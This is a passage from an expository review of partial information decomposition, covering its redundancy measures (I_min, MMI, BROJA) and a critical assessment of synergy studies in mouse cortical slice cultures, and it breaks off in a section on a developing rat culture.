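# Partial Information Decomposition in Neuroscience and Its Lessons for Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks

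## What partial information decomposition measures

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method from information theory for describing how several variables together carry information about another. It splits that information into redundancy, which each variable carries on its own; unique information, which only one variable carries; and synergy, which is available only from the variables together. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. Neuroscientists have since applied it to slices of mouse cortex kept alive in a dish, recordings from monkeys performing a task, and human brain scans. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks.

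People who want to understand a biological or artificial network usually begin by examining its units one at a time. This misses any information that two units carry only jointly, and a reliable measure of synergy would show how much is missed. How well published synergy values measure this depends a good deal on how researchers compute them.

### Information in bits

The raw material is Claude Shannon's mutual information, which builds on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable T:

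H(T) = Σ p(t) log₂ [1 / p(t)]

The sum runs over all values t that T can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information, in the definition that Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, give, is the entropy of one variable minus whatever uncertainty remains, on average, after an observer learns the other:

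I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X)

The mutual information between X and T is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about T. It is symmetric, captures nonlinear as well as linear relationships, and is zero only when X and T are independent.

Conditional mutual information is the same subtraction for an observer who already has a further variable in hand:

I(T; X₁ | X₂) = H(T | X₂) − H(T | X₁, X₂)

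Knowing X₂ first can reduce the information X₁ adds. If X₁ is a copy of X₂, it adds none, however informative it is by itself. Knowing X₂ can also increase the information X₁ adds, when X₁ is informative only in combination with X₂. Both effects can occur in the same system, and Shannon's quantities do not separate them.

### Three equations, four unknowns

Take two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target T. The sources might be two neurons and the target a stimulus, or a third neuron that receives signals from both. PID divides the total information into four atoms: redundancy R, the unique informations U₁ and U₂, and synergy S. They have to satisfy

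I(T; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(T; X₁) = R + U₁

I(T; X₂) = R + U₂

The three values on the left can be calculated from the joint probabilities of the variables, but three equations are not enough to determine the four atoms on the right. One atom has to be defined from outside Shannon's theory, and the other three can then be found by subtraction. Most proposals define the redundancy, using a formula called the redundancy measure.

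Subtracting the third equation from the first gives I(T; X₁ | X₂) = U₁ + S, so a conditional mutual information always combines unique information and synergy. Transfer entropy, which neuroscientists use heavily, is a conditional mutual information. It measures the information that one signal's past provides about a second signal's future beyond what the second signal's own past provides. It therefore combines the unique information in the first signal's past with any synergy between the two pasts.

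Two logic gates illustrate what the equations do and do not determine. Each gate has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

An XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the inputs are independent fair bits, together they provide 1 bit of information about the output. Either input alone provides none, so I(T; X₁) and I(T; X₂) are both zero. Because no atom may be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must also be zero, and the whole bit is synergy. This result doesn't require choosing a redundancy measure.

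An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The entropy of its output is 0.811 bits, which is again the total information the two inputs carry about it. If one input is 0, the output must be 0, but if that input is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing one input therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so each input alone carries 0.311 bits. This time the equations don't determine the redundancy, which can be anything from zero to 0.311 bits. A redundancy of zero would give each input 0.311 bits of unique information and leave 0.189 bits of synergy. A redundancy of 0.311 bits would leave no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, Griffith and Koch (2012) used their own measure and could only place the AND gate's synergy between 0.270 and 0.5 bits.

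The three measures that matter most for the neuroscience literature all put redundancy at the top of the range, at 0.311 bits, with 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. A 0 on either input determines the output, so the inputs partly duplicate each other as evidence about the output, even though neither carries any information about the other. Griffith and Koch asserted in earlier versions of their paper that independent inputs could not have redundancy, and later corrected themselves.

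### Three ways to fix the redundancy

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, starts from the observation that mutual information is an average over the target's values. Two sources can carry equally many bits on average and yet be informative about different values. So I_min first takes each value t separately and computes the specific information, which is how much a source reduces the surprise of that value:

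I(T = t; Xᵢ) = Σ p(xᵢ | t) [log₂ 1/p(t) − log₂ 1/p(t | xᵢ)]

The sum runs over the values of the source. The redundancy is the smaller of the two specific informations, averaged over the target's values:

I_min = Σ p(t) · min { I(T = t; X₁), I(T = t; X₂) }

For the AND gate, each input supplies 1 bit of information about an output of 1, because knowing the input reduces the surprise of that output from 2 bits to 1. Each input supplies roughly 0.082 bits about an output of 0. Weighted by the outputs' probabilities, one quarter and three quarters, these values average 0.311 bits.

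Minimum mutual information (MMI) leaves out the value-by-value step:

R = min { I(T; X₁), I(T; X₂) }

Under MMI, the redundancy is all the information the weaker source carries about the target. The weaker source therefore never has unique information, and the synergy is what it adds for an observer who already has the stronger one. Each input of the AND gate carries 0.311 bits, so R is 0.311 bits. For some other distributions, the result depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. Williams and Beer describe a target with three equally likely values, where each source singles out a different value. Each source carries 0.918 bits, all of which MMI counts as redundant, while I_min puts the redundancy at 0.585 bits.

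BROJA, named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, starts from unique information. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) imagine an agent who must choose an action, with a reward that depends on an unseen target. Source X₁ has unique information relative to X₂ if, under some reward scheme, an agent who observes X₁ does better than one who observes X₂. Each agent sees only one source, so how well it can do depends on how that source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that unique information, and with it redundancy, should depend only on the two source-target pairs, while synergy alone should depend on the full joint distribution.

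This leads to a definition by minimisation. Consider every joint distribution Q that agrees with the real one, P, on the pair (T, X₁) and on the pair (T, X₂), but is otherwise free to rearrange how the sources go together. Find the Q with the least joint information and call the excess synergy:

S = I_P(T; X₁, X₂) − min over Q of I_Q(T; X₁, X₂)

The AND gate illustrates the procedure. Its inputs are independent, but suppose we replace them with two inputs that are always equal. Half of the time both are 0 and the output is 0. The other half both are 1, and the output is 0 or 1 equally often. Each input has the same joint distribution with the output as in the real gate. But the second input now copies the first, so the pair carries only 0.311 bits about the output, the same as either input alone. No permitted distribution can go lower, because a pair always carries at least as much information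 as one of its members. The real gate's inputs together carry 0.811 bits, and the difference of 0.5 bits is the synergy.

The measures agree on AND largely because the gate is symmetric, and they can disagree on real data, but the order of their redundancy values is fixed. Unique information cannot be negative, so no redundancy can exceed the MMI value. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that BROJA gives the smallest redundancy of any measure that depends only on each source's joint distribution with the target, a class that includes I_min. All the measures use the same total information and the same values for the information each source carries alone, so a measure that reports more redundancy must also report more synergy, by the same amount. For the same probabilities, BROJA therefore gives the lowest synergy, MMI the highest, and I_min a value between them or equal to one of them.

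The choice of measure makes no difference in one large class of cases. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, proved that when all the variables are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped and linearly related) and the target is a single variable, every measure that depends only on the source-target pairs reduces to MMI. Researchers who treat brain scans as Gaussian often rely on this result. Agreement between I_min, BROJA and MMI under those conditions is guaranteed by the theorem, so it adds no evidence. The measures may differ when the target has two or more dimensions.

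Barrett's formulas also show what synergy can mean in a purely linear system. If each source has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the redundancy is 0.21 bits, whatever the correlation between the sources. The synergy is 0.29 bits if the sources are uncorrelated and 0.08 bits if they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. So two uncorrelated sources whose effects add up show more synergy than redundancy. Barrett traces this surplus to the logarithm in Shannon's formula. The surplus vanishes for uncorrelated sources if information is measured as reduction in variance instead.

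A source can contribute synergy without being correlated with the target. Suppose X₁ has a correlation of 0.5 with both the target and X₂, while X₂ has no correlation with the target. X₂ provides no information about the target by itself, yet it adds 0.08 bits to what X₁ provides because it accounts for some of the noise in X₁. This example involves nothing like an XOR gate, which seems worth remembering whenever a paper describes synergy as "computation" or "integration".

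In practice, researchers choose a measure based more on the type of data they have than on a view of what redundancy is. *Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition* (Newman, Varley and colleagues, 2022) counts close to a dozen competing redundancy functions, none of them accepted as the standard. I_min and BROJA suit discrete data, such as the presence or absence of a spike, and most of the studies in the review used I_min. MMI is exact for Gaussian data, which makes it the natural candidate for functional brain scans.

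### Why studies stop at two sources

A cortical neuron has far more than two inputs, and PID extends in principle to any number of sources. With three, new kinds of atom appear, such as information available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 in combination. Each atom corresponds to one way of sharing information among groups of sources. The number of atoms for n sources is the nth Dedekind number, from a sequence in combinatorics, minus two. The number of equations constraining the atoms grows much more slowly, since there is only one mutual information for each group of sources.

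| Sources | Mutual informations available | Atoms to determine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

With two sources, defining one atom is enough to determine the others. With three, the mutual informations leave eleven atoms undetermined, and the definition of redundancy has to cover groups of sources as well as single sources. Bertschinger and colleagues report that BROJA redundancy cannot be extended to three sources within Williams and Beer's scheme while keeping all atoms non-negative. The probabilities also become harder to estimate, because each extra on-off neuron doubles the number of joint states that a recording must sample.

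Nearly all neuroscience studies therefore use two sources and one target. In recordings of single neurons, these form a triad of two sending neurons and the one receiving neuron they both predict. A large recording contains thousands of triads, and researchers decompose each separately. This approach cannot detect synergy among three or more inputs, and two inputs may look synergistic or redundant because of a third that the analysis leaves out.

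The analyst assigns the labels "source" and "target". Williams and Beer stress that the decomposition changes when a source and the target are swapped, and Barrett warns against interpreting the labels as dynamical roles. For example, a neuron can be a "source" of information about a stimulus that caused it to fire.

### Synergy before 2010

Neuroscientists were measuring synergy well before PID existed. They used a single number, the information in the pair minus the sum of the informations in its members:

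I(T; X₁, X₂) − I(T; X₁) − I(T; X₂) = S − R

The expression on the right comes from substituting the three PID equations. It is positive when synergy exceeds redundancy and negative when redundancy exceeds synergy. Calculating it requires no redundancy measure. Griffith and Koch trace it to 1993 work by Timothy Gawne and Barry Richmond on neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex.

In an early application to behaving animals, Gat and Tishby's *Synergy and redundancy among brain cells of behaving monkeys* (1999) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember where a light had appeared and touch the place after a delay of up to 32 seconds. The target was the type of trial, "Go" or "No-Go", and the sources were cells in the frontal cortex. The cells in one pair carried 0.068 and 0.083 bits separately and 0.209 bits together, 38 per cent more than their sum. At least one pair or group of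 cells showed significant positive synergy in 18 of 19 sessions. No pair or group did in nine sessions from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

The contrast is suggestive, but the striatal cells differed in type and location, and the target was also different (before or after the reward). Requiring only "at least one" example per session is also a lenient criterion. Gat and Tishby noted that their method gives only a lower bound on each information value, so synergy can appear where there is none if the bound is tighter for pairs than for single cells. They thought their estimates were conservative.

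Gat and Tishby took their formula from Naama Brenner and colleagues, who had devised it for the spikes of a single neuron. In *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* (journal version 2000), Brenner's group studied H1, a motion-sensitive cell in the blowfly's visual system. They found that the whole spike train carried more information about the moving image than its individual spikes added together. In 2003, Elad Schneidman, William Bialek and Michael Berry set out a general framework for populations of neurons, with the net difference as its measure of synergy.

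Peter Latham and Sheila Nirenberg replied in 2005 that the net difference is a poor guide to whether correlations between neurons matter. It can be zero when decoding requires the correlations and positive when it doesn't. They preferred ΔI, which measures what a decoder loses by ignoring the correlations. ΔI is useful, but it doesn't measure synergy. Griffith and Koch note that ΔI for the AND gate is 0.104 bits, below the minimum synergy the equations allow, 0.189 bits. In an example from the 2003 paper, ΔI exceeds the total information, 0.0145 bits against 0.0140, so it cannot be a share of that total.

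An example from Griffith and Koch, which adds a shared bit to an XOR gate, shows the flaw in the net difference that PID was meant to fix. One source consists of the bits W and A, and the other of W and B, where A and B are independent. The target consists of W and the XOR of A and B. Together the sources determine the target, so they provide 2 bits of information about it. Each source alone reveals W but nothing about the XOR, so it provides 1 bit. The net difference is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, although the system contains one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

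The result is also zero when the target consists of two independent bits and each source carries one of them, because there is no redundancy or synergy. Gat and Tishby found values near zero for most of their striatal data and interpreted them as a sign that the cells fired independently. Equal amounts of synergy and redundancy would have produced the same result.

Synergy and redundancy can also cancel within an average. In *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2006) found that some individual firing patterns in groups of retinal cells were synergistic and others redundant. These partly cancelled in the average, and the researchers proposed this as the reason earlier studies had reported such small values. With three sources, interaction information, the usual extension of the net measure, no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy.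 Williams and Beer show that it equals +1 bit both for a three-input parity gate, which is purely synergistic, and for three copies of the target, which are purely redundant.

Neuroscience's "two decades" of experience with synergy include this earlier work. Papers have reported separate figures for synergy and redundancy only since 2010, so "no synergy" in an earlier paper usually means no *net* synergy.

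### What to ask of a synergy figure

Reporting synergy and redundancy separately requires precautions that reporting only their difference did not. The synergy value depends on how synergy is defined, so a paper should name the measure it used, and the result is more convincing if it holds under another measure that could have given a different answer. The amount of data matters because information estimates from short recordings are biased. Wibral and colleagues add that even a clearly non-zero value usually needs to be compared with a null model, which is artificial data that keep some properties of the recording and destroy others. What the comparison can rule out depends on which properties the null model keeps. Replication by another group with new animals or newly trained networks is a much stronger check than reanalysis of the same recordings by the same laboratory.

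Newman and colleagues caution that PID finds statistical dependencies but does not by itself explain what mechanism produces them. To learn whether a synergistic group of units does anything for the system, researchers have to disable the group and see what the system can no longer do.

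## Synergy in slice cultures of mouse cortex: four studies of 25 recordings

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers at Indiana University and their collaborators published four PID studies of where synergy is highest in local networks of neurons, using mouse cortex kept alive in a dish. The findings fit together well, but they don't independently confirm one another because all four studies analysed the same 25 recordings.

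### From a slice of cortex to a set of triads

The recordings come from organotypic cultures, slices of brain that keep much of their original structure as they mature in a dish. Timme, Ito and colleagues (2016) describe the method in the most detail in *High-Degree Neurons Feed Cortical Computations*. They took slices from six-day-old mice, cultured them for two to four weeks, and laid each on an array of 512 electrodes spaced 60 micrometres apart. The array covered about 0.9 by 1.9 millimetres and recorded for an hour, sampling 20,000 times a second. Nothing stimulated the tissue, so all the activity was spontaneous. The analysis used only the electrodes under somatosensory cortex, which processes touch in an intact animal.

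An electrode picks up spikes from several nearby cells, and one cell's spikes reach several electrodes. Spike sorting assigns each spike to a cell by the shape of its waveform, which the researchers compared across seven adjacent electrodes. They discarded duplicates and any cell with fewer than 100 spikes in the hour. This left 98 to 594 neurons per recording and 7,735 in total. The neurons fired 2.1 times a second on average. Timme and colleagues estimate that the array covered roughly 10,000 neurons, so a typical recording captured about 3 per cent.

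The next step was to find out which neurons predict which others. For every ordered pair, the researchers calculated the transfer entropy from the sender X to the receiver Y:

TE(X → Y) = I(Y's next state; X's past | Y's past)

Each state is binary, a spike or no spike in a short time bin. Suppose X fires at random and Y repeats X's state one bin later. X's past then carries information about Y that Y's own past lacks, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is positive. If both neurons fire in every second bin, X's past still predicts Y, but Y's own past predicts it equally well, so the transfer entropy is zero.

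The bins and delays covered three overlapping windows, 0.05–3, 1.6–6.4 and 3.5–14 milliseconds, chosen to match the time a signal takes to pass from one cortical neuron to the next. Timme and colleagues used only the two longer windows. The later studies used all three and treated each recording as three networks, for a total of 75 networks from 25 recordings.

Even unrelated neurons show some transfer entropy in a finite recording, so the researchers made 5,000 surrogates for each pair by jittering the spikes (moving each one by a small random amount). They accepted a link if fewer than five surrogates had a higher transfer entropy than the real data, which corresponds to p < 0.001. About half a per cent of all possible links passed. One network in *Computation is concentrated in rich clubs of local cortical networks* (Faber, Timme and colleagues, 2019) had 286 neurons and 480 significant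 links out of a possible 81,510. At this threshold, about 80 links would pass by chance if no neuron influenced any other, so perhaps one accepted link in six is spurious even if the test works as intended.

Two neurons with significant links to the same third neuron form a triad with it. PID then divides the information that the two senders' pasts carry about the receiver's next state, given the receiver's own past:

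S = TE({X₁, X₂} → Y) − TE(X₁ → Y) − TE(X₂ → Y) + R

The redundancy R is calculated with I_min, Williams and Beer's original measure. Any synergy between one sender and the receiver's own past is part of that sender's transfer entropy, so it does not count towards S.

The selection of triads can miss synergy because each sender must have a significant link of its own to the receiver. If two neurons drove a third like the inputs of an XOR gate, each would have zero transfer entropy to it, so the procedure would never examine the pair, even though their joint effect would be purely synergistic.

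Finally, the researchers divided every value by the receiver's entropy. A neuron that fires 2.1 times a second has an entropy of only about 0.02 bits per one-millisecond bin, so the raw values are tiny and depend heavily on firing rate. In Faber and colleagues' networks, the normalised synergy was typically 0.025, which means that synergy accounted for 2.5 per cent of the uncertainty about the receiver's next state. The two senders' transfer entropies typically summed to 11 per cent of that uncertainty.

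### Where synergy is high

Timme and colleagues found that a triad's synergy did not rise with the receiver's in-degree, the number of links it receives, even though a neuron with more inputs has more to combine. The correlations centred near zero across recordings, leaning slightly negative. In most recordings, however, synergy rose with the out-degree of the senders, the number of links they send. The evidence consists of 40 correlations from two timescales. Timme and colleagues also built a toy network of 20 input and 20 output units that reproduced the pattern, but they had tuned its wiring rule to do so, and they present the model as a source of hypotheses.

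Neurons with many inputs might instead combine them in groups of three or more, which triads cannot reveal. Timme and colleagues tested this by measuring how much information each further input adds, up to six inputs. This gain sets an upper limit on the synergy that requires all the inputs together. The gain stayed level or fell slowly, and they concluded that higher-order synergy does not dominate in neurons with many inputs, but called for more work. Faber and colleagues later cited the result as showing that triads account for the vast majority of the information gained. This overstates the result, because if each further input adds about as much as the one before, the third to sixth inputs together add more than the second did.

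Faber and colleagues also considered the strength of the links as well as their number, scoring each neuron by the total transfer entropy of its incoming and outgoing links. They looked for rich clubs, groups of high-scoring neurons that share more of the network's strongest links among themselves than they do after the links are shuffled. Every network had significant rich clubs, typically made up of the top 10 to 50 per cent of neurons. For each network, the researchers picked one of the significant cut-offs at random to define the club. Triads whose receiver was in the club had a mean normalised synergy of 0.027, against 0.010 for the others.

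The paper describes this difference as "270% greater" in one place and about 160 per cent in others. The two values being compared have a ratio of 2.7, which is 170 per cent more, and Newman and colleagues use "2.7 times" in their review. Receivers in the rich club accounted for 87.7 per cent of all the synergy in a network. Well-connected neurons belong to more triads, so they would have a large share even if every triad had the same synergy. However, Faber and colleagues found that the club's share of the synergy exceeded its share of the triads at every significant cut-off.

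The third study looked at how similar the two senders are. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether correlated firing helps neurons communicate or wastes capacity on repetition. Sherrill, Timme and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated activity favors synergistic processing in local cortical networks in vitro*, measured the mutual information between the senders as a share of the maximum possible. At the three short timescales, the median share was only about 0.8 per cent. They sorted the triads of each network into ten equal groups by this share, and the median synergy rose almost steadily from group to group, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Taking group medians removes most of the scatter, so this correlation is a poor guide to how well one could predict the synergy of a single triad. A tenfold increase in mutual information went with only a roughly threefold increase in synergy.

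The last study, *Partial information decomposition reveals that synergistic neural integration is greater downstream* (Sherrill, Timme and colleagues, 2021), sorted triads by their additional links, which were either recurrent (between the two senders) or feedback (from the receiver back to a sender). Mean normalised synergy was 0.0080 in triads with no recurrent link, 0.012 with one and 0.014 with two. It fell with feedback links, from 0.012 with none to 0.011 with one and 0.008 with two. Triads with more recurrent than feedback links made up 14 per cent of all triads and accounted for 20 per cent of the synergy. Those with more feedback than recurrent links were about as common but accounted for only 10 per cent.

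### Does synergy simply follow transfer entropy?

These findings overlap, because neurons with many outgoing links probably belong to rich clubs, whose members are likely to be linked to each other and to fire together. The strength of the connections may explain all of the findings. In Faber and colleagues' data, synergy correlated with the summed transfer entropy of the two senders in every network, with a median correlation of 0.76. Synergy varied over about four orders of magnitude within a network, but its ratio to transfer entropy varied over only about one and a half, with a median of 0.24. The ratio was about the same inside and outside rich clubs, and if anything slightly lower inside. Rich-club triads therefore have more synergy largely because they have more transfer entropy, which the researchers had used to define the rich club.

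I_min itself makes such a relationship likely. Suppose two senders carry separate information, so that the pair's transfer entropy equals the sum of their individual transfer entropies. The equation for S then makes synergy equal to redundancy, and I_min can set redundancy as high as the weaker sender's entire transfer entropy. Strong connections would then produce high synergy even if the receiver only added up its inputs.

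Faber and colleagues addressed this worry with a null model, shuffling spike times in a way that preserved each sender's transfer entropy but disrupted the joint firing of the two senders. The shuffled data still had more synergy inside rich clubs than outside at two of the three timescales, so part of the effect follows from strong links alone. The real synergy was higher still, with a median z-score of 13.31, and the excess was significant in 66 of the 75 networks. Transfer entropy therefore does not explain all of the synergy in rich clubs. The z-score does not measure how much is left over, because it gives the excess in units of the null model's spread, which can be very small for an hour of data.

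A second check replaced I_min with the smallest redundancy the equations allow. Synergy then equals the pair's joint transfer entropy minus the sum of the two senders' individual transfer entropies, or zero if the result is negative. It would be zero in the example of the two additive senders. Triads in the rich club still had more synergy than other triads (0.011 against 0.006). No redundancy measure can give a lower synergy, so this is the most convincing of the checks, although setting negative values to zero lets noise raise the averages.

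Two further checks are harder to interpret. When Faber and colleagues used regression to remove the effect of the receiver's total incoming strength, synergy was still higher in rich clubs, but the ratio of synergy to transfer entropy was not. This may be because the regression covers all of a receiver's links, while the ratio covers only the two in the triad. They also estimated how each neuron's firing depends on its total input and split the neurons into a more linear and a more nonlinear half. The nonlinear half made up 70 per cent of neurons inside rich clubs and 42 per cent outside. This check doesn't require PID, but it uses the same spike trains, and a neuron with stronger inputs may look more nonlinear only because those inputs cover more of its response curve.

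Connection strength is also a factor in the result on similar senders. The total information that senders carried about the receiver rose with the mutual information between the senders, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Redundancy also rose, but by less in absolute terms, and Sherrill and colleagues attribute the higher synergy to the widening gap between total information and redundancy.

### Results that change with the measure

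The 2020 study also examined the relationship at much longer timescales, up to three seconds. At these timescales the senders were far more correlated, with a median mutual information of about 20 per cent of the maximum, and the relationship with synergy turned negative, with a rank correlation of −0.77. The change in direction occurred at a mutual information of around 7 per cent of the maximum. Sherrill and colleagues proposed that some correlation between senders increases synergy but too much reduces it.

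Sherrill and colleagues could not fully separate the level of correlation from the timescale, because the two rose together. The best evidence that correlation itself matters comes from the window centred on 48 milliseconds, where synergy rose and then fell as correlation increased within a single timescale. A more serious problem is that the reversal disappeared when they used the smallest possible redundancy, and synergy rose with correlation at long timescales as well. They suggest that this stricter measure registers only triads with a lot of synergy, in which redundancy has not yet taken over. That may be right, but the fall at long timescales still appears under only one measure, while the rise at short timescales appears under both. According to *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, the interpretation of such an analysis depends on choices like bin size and time delay.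 Here, both the bins and the redundancy measure can change whether synergy rises or falls with correlation.

The 2021 study tested its results in more ways than any of the others. The table shows the two effects under each test, with rank correlations where Sherrill and colleagues give them in the main text.

| Quantity | More recurrent links | More feedback links |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy divided by receiver entropy | Rises (0.25) | Falls (−0.22) |
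| Raw synergy | Rises (0.15) | Rises (0.10) |
| Raw synergy, effect of receiver entropy removed | Rises (0.34) | No significant relation (−0.03) |
| Normalised synergy, effect of feedforward strength removed | Rises (0.37) | Falls slightly (−0.11) |
| Normalised synergy, effect of all link strengths removed | No significant relation (0.07) | No significant relation (−0.04) |
| Normalised synergy under BROJA | Rises | Falls |
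| Raw interaction information (net synergy) | No significant relation | No significant relation |

The sign of the feedback effect depends on whether synergy is divided by the receiver's entropy. Receivers that send more feedback links have higher entropy, so the division lowers their synergy more. Both results are correct, because triads with more feedback contain more bits of synergy, but those bits make up a smaller share of the receiver's uncertainty. The effect also weakens once the strength of the feedforward links, from the senders to the receiver, is taken into account. A small negative correlation remained, but feedback was no longer significant in the analysis of variance. Feedforward links tend to be weaker where there is more feedback, and Sherrill and colleagues could not separate the two influences.

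The recurrence effect is much more robust. It has the same sign when synergy is measured in raw bits, although the analysis of variance for raw synergy fell short of significance (p = 0.08). It remains after controlling for feedforward strength and disappears only when the strength of the recurrent links is also controlled for. The result is therefore better described by how strongly the senders are coupled than by how many links join them.

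The agreement between I_min and BROJA supports the finding that recurrent links go with more synergy. Spike trains are discrete, so Barrett's theorem for Gaussian variables does not force the two measures to agree, and BROJA is the stricter test of synergy. The absence of an effect in interaction information complicates the finding. Interaction information is an older measure, equal to synergy minus redundancy, so if recurrence leaves it unchanged, synergy can rise only as much as redundancy does. The result would then be the same as finding that recurrent links go with more redundancy, which is expected of neurons that influence each other.

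Sherrill and colleagues found that redundancy rose along with synergy, which is how they explain the flat net difference. They regard the separate figures as an advantage of PID, since the older measure would have missed both increases. However, in raw bits under BROJA, synergy rose with recurrence while redundancy showed no significant trend. The finding also depends on accepting that synergy and redundancy are separate quantities that a suitable formula can recover. Someone who trusted only Shannon's quantities would see triads with more total information and no change in the balance between synergy and redundancy.

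### Links that may not exist

These studies build every triad from links detected by pairwise transfer entropy, which is calculated for one sender and one receiver without accounting for other neurons. It may therefore show a direct link from X₁ to Y when X₁ drives X₂ and X₂ drives Y, or when a fourth neuron drives both X₁ and Y. Newman and colleagues list this as a caveat to their own group's work.

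In *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, Novelli and Lizier (2021) measured the errors of pairwise methods in simulations, where the true network is known. The methods could not control false links, and the problem grew with more data. The inferred networks were too clustered, with too many highly connected nodes and inflated rich-club coefficients. The culture studies relate these same features to synergy. For example, Sherrill and colleagues found that triads with one additional link made up 24 per cent of the total, against about 2 per cent expected in random networks, and some of that excess could come from the inference method.

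The alternative is multivariate transfer entropy, which looks for the smallest set of senders that together account for a receiver's activity. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) developed a version for large networks that avoids redundant links and can capture synergistic ones. But this approach needs more data, and no method can directly account for the 97 per cent of neurons that the array did not record.

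Genuine links pose a related problem, because their measured strength depends on the surrounding network. Novelli, Atay and colleagues (2019) derived this dependence for linearly coupled units in *Deriving pairwise transfer entropy from network structure and motifs*. Pairwise transfer entropy increases with the number of inputs to the sender and decreases with the number of inputs to the receiver. It also increases when there are several routes from sender to receiver. A recurrent link creates such a route, from X₁ to Y through X₂. If synergy follows transfer entropy, these additional routes could account for some of the recurrence effect, and the decrease for receivers with many inputs might help explain why Timme and colleagues found no relationship with in-degree.

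Sherrill and colleagues partly answer this concern for the recurrence effect. The effect persisted when they removed the influence of feedforward strength, and when they re-sorted the triads using conditional transfer entropy, which takes the other members of the triad into account. The re-sorting changed the mix of triad types significantly, so the original labels were not entirely reliable, but the conclusion held with the new ones. False links are less of a problem for the rich-club result than they may seem. They cast doubt on whether the cultures contain rich clubs of the reported strength, but the comparison of synergy requires only a ranking of neurons by transfer entropy.

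### One set of recordings

The four studies share their cultures, spike sorting, link detection and main redundancy measure, and Nicholas Timme and John Beggs co-wrote all four. An artefact in the recordings would therefore affect every result. Newman and colleagues describe patterns "replicated across multiple studies", but the studies of these 25 cultures used the same data to address different questions. Independent evidence has to come from other recordings, such as the macaque data in which Newman and colleagues report finding several of the same patterns.

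Counting 75 networks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the three networks from each culture contain the same neurons and spikes, and their time windows overlap. Several of the published p-values are near 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, the signed-rank test's result when all 75 networks differ in the same direction. If all 25 cultures differ in the same direction, the test gives about 10⁻⁵. That is still strong evidence that the effects are present in these cultures, and the main effects held when the researchers analysed each timescale separately.

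In the 2021 study, only 15 of the 75 networks had enough triads of every type to be analyzed individually. Synergy was positively correlated with recurrence in all 15. Its correlation with feedback was negative in ten and positive in three, so the feedback result is again the weaker one.

### Is synergy computation?

Timme and colleagues call synergy "computation", as do Faber and colleagues. By 2021, Sherrill and colleagues preferred "synergistic integration", which they describe as a proxy for a type of computation. The reasoning is that a neuron produces synergy when it combines two signals but not when it merely passes one on. Timme and colleagues repeatedly say they do not claim that synergy is the best or only measure of computation. Still, the word affects how readers understand the results, because "rich clubs perform most of the network's computation" is a much bigger claim than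 "the next spikes of well-connected neurons are easier to predict from pairs of neurons than from single ones".

"Computation" is a poor term for synergy. A neuron that reliably inverted a single input would be computing something in the ordinary sense but would show no synergy. Barrett's linear examples have plenty of synergy, but most people would say they compute nothing beyond addition.

The synergy may not arise in the receiver. Cultures of this age produce bursts that typically last one to ten seconds. Two senders firing together are better evidence of a burst than either one alone, so the pair could predict the receiver's spike even if the receiver never combines their signals. Faber and colleagues tested for such slow influences by jittering the senders' spikes over three times the length of the analysis window and subtracting whatever synergy and transfer entropy remained. Their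 results held, so the bursts as a whole are an unlikely explanation. This correction would not remove synergy caused by common input from unrecorded neurons within a few milliseconds.

Cultures also have no sensory input, which raises the question of what the information is about. Faber and colleagues reply that it is about the receiver's next state, which a sender's past helps predict whether the activity began with a touch or spontaneously. This is correct for transfer entropy, but it limits the findings, because none of the synergy concerns anything outside the dish. Faber and colleagues accept that spontaneous activity in a culture probably has a different structure from activity driven by the senses. The recordings also mostly miss inhibition, because when neurons fire this rarely, an increase in spikes is much easier to detect than a decrease.

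All four studies only observed the cultures. To find out whether a receiver combines two inputs, an experimenter would have to silence or stimulate the senders, separately and together, and compare the responses. Timme and colleagues suggested controlling neurons with light in later work on living animals, where imaging also makes it easier to identify each cell's type.

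## Do the culture findings recur in other preparations?

By 2022, Newman and colleagues considered the existence of synergy in neural circuits well replicated. Synergy is easy to find, however, because even two inputs that a receiver adds together can show it. The slice studies made more specific claims about where synergy is high, and testing those claims requires other tissue or other animals, and preferably other analysts. Researchers have also applied PID to data from a maturing culture, cultures exposed to a drug, and monkeys performing tasks. None of these papers is presented as a preregistered replication, and each changed several parts of the method at once, so a match or mismatch with the slice results needs some interpretation.

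### One culture over five weeks

Wibral, Finn and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Information Modification in Developing Neural Networks via Partial Information Decomposition*, followed a single culture of about 50,000 rat neurons as it matured. Unlike a slice, this culture began as unconnected cells from embryonic cortex, which grew into a network on the electrodes. Wibral and colleagues used recordings from a public repository, made on days 7, 14, 21, 28 and 34, each more than half an hour long.

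They chose 16 electrodes that became at least moderately active, which gives 240 ordered pairs. They did not sort the spikes, so each electrode's signal is multi-unit activity, the combined firing of nearby neurons. They estimate from the low average rate, under 3.5 spikes a second, that only one or two neurons contributed to each signal.

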